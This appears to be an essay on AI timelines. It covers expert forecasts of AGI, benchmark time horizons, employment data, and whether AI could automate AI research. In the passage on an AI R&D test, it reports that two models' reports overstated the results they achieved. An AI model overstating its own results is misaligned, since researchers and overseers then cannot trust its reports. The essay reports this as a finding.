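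In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on something closer to a job, using real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. One small research organisation is hardly typical of the economy, but its staff know what work they would accept from a colleague.

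### Better than nine employees in ten

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform employees. Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that does better than the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in *every* primarily non-physical occupation. The system is compared with people's performance in 2025, and it may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

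The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It is the midpoint only of the cases in which AGI arrives before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. (These figures combine medians from separate questions, so they are approximate.)

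The median expert also expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. This is consistent with the later date, because an 80% success rate would be poor for one of the best employees in a firm, and software is only one field. The definition covers every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the one AI masters last.

METR's time horizon works as a measure because longer software tasks are generally harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index found no such pattern in freelance work. Models fail at some tasks a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but take minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours. AI that can do a full day of programming might therefore fail at an hour-long task in another field.

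These considerations justify some delay, but they don't clearly support twenty years over five or forty. If time horizons kept doubling every seven months from 2030 to 2050, they would reach tens of millions of years of full-time work. An expert who gives both dates must believe either that this trend will not continue or that the remaining obstacles have almost nothing to do with the length of tasks. Either could be true, but a forecaster can't use a software trend to estimate how long the other obstacles will last. The date for matching workers therefore seems to depend much more on judgement than the date for the test does. Published researchers also give dates for tasks and for occupations that are decades apart.

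### What employment figures can show

Employment figures might show whether AI is already replacing many office workers, but comparing occupations is more informative than counting all office jobs, since the total can also fall when borrowing becomes expensive or employers have hired too many people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) distinguishes between using AI to automate work and using it to help a person do the work. Across occupations, only the automating uses were correlated with employment trends. This is consistent with AI replacing some workers, although the jobs that are easiest to hand over to AI may also be the easiest to cut or send abroad. As of May 2026, seven of the lab's 12 indicators of a wider economic transformation showed no evidence of one.

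Even a proven effect on jobs wouldn't mean that AI had matched workers. A firm whose staff became 20% more productive might hire fewer people even though AI couldn't do any of their jobs alone. In radiology, employment rose as AI improved. Employment is therefore a poor measure of what AI can do.

### Whether AI research could shorten the wait

People who expect human-level AI soon can also cite Medicare's payment rule. It would keep radiologists in work even if AI read every scan perfectly, so their employment is no evidence that AI can't read scans. A forecast of when a capable system will exist can therefore come true years before employers use the system. But such rules explain only part of the gap between passing tests and matching workers. The Remote Labor Index doesn't require a licence, and in July 2026 the best model still failed five out of every six projects.

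They also argue that AI could soon speed up the research that produces better AI. Here the obstacles to adoption are about as low as they could be. The company that builds the system is also the employer, and AI researchers know from experience what the job involves. How much this would shorten the wait depends on how much of the wait is research. If a fraction *f* of it is research that AI can do *s* times faster, the new wait is

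new wait = old wait × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If AI made research ten times faster, the panel's twenty-year gap between eight-hour software tasks and AGI would shrink to 11 years if research accounts for half of it, and to less than four if research accounts for 90%. People who disagree about dates may therefore agree about how much AI will speed up research but disagree about how much of the delay comes from other work, such as testing systems in real workplaces.

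*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of how well AI does such research by itself. Models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, and even they didn't fully solve the task.

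The comparison was demanding because the human method was good enough to publish, and most human attempts to invent a training method probably fail too. The test also covers only one invention, so it can't show how often AI would succeed at others.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) points to the same weakness. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors, who graded the results, rejected both attempts.

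AI can make researchers faster without replacing them, and doing all the engineering is already a great help. But if people still have to choose the questions and recognise when an approach has failed, their time will limit how far research can speed up. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that a shortage of computing power or the need for data from real-world experiments could hold back even agents that learned to do both. Learning the unwritten parts of other people's jobs may require a lot of this data, and an AI system can't collect it any faster than the work happens.
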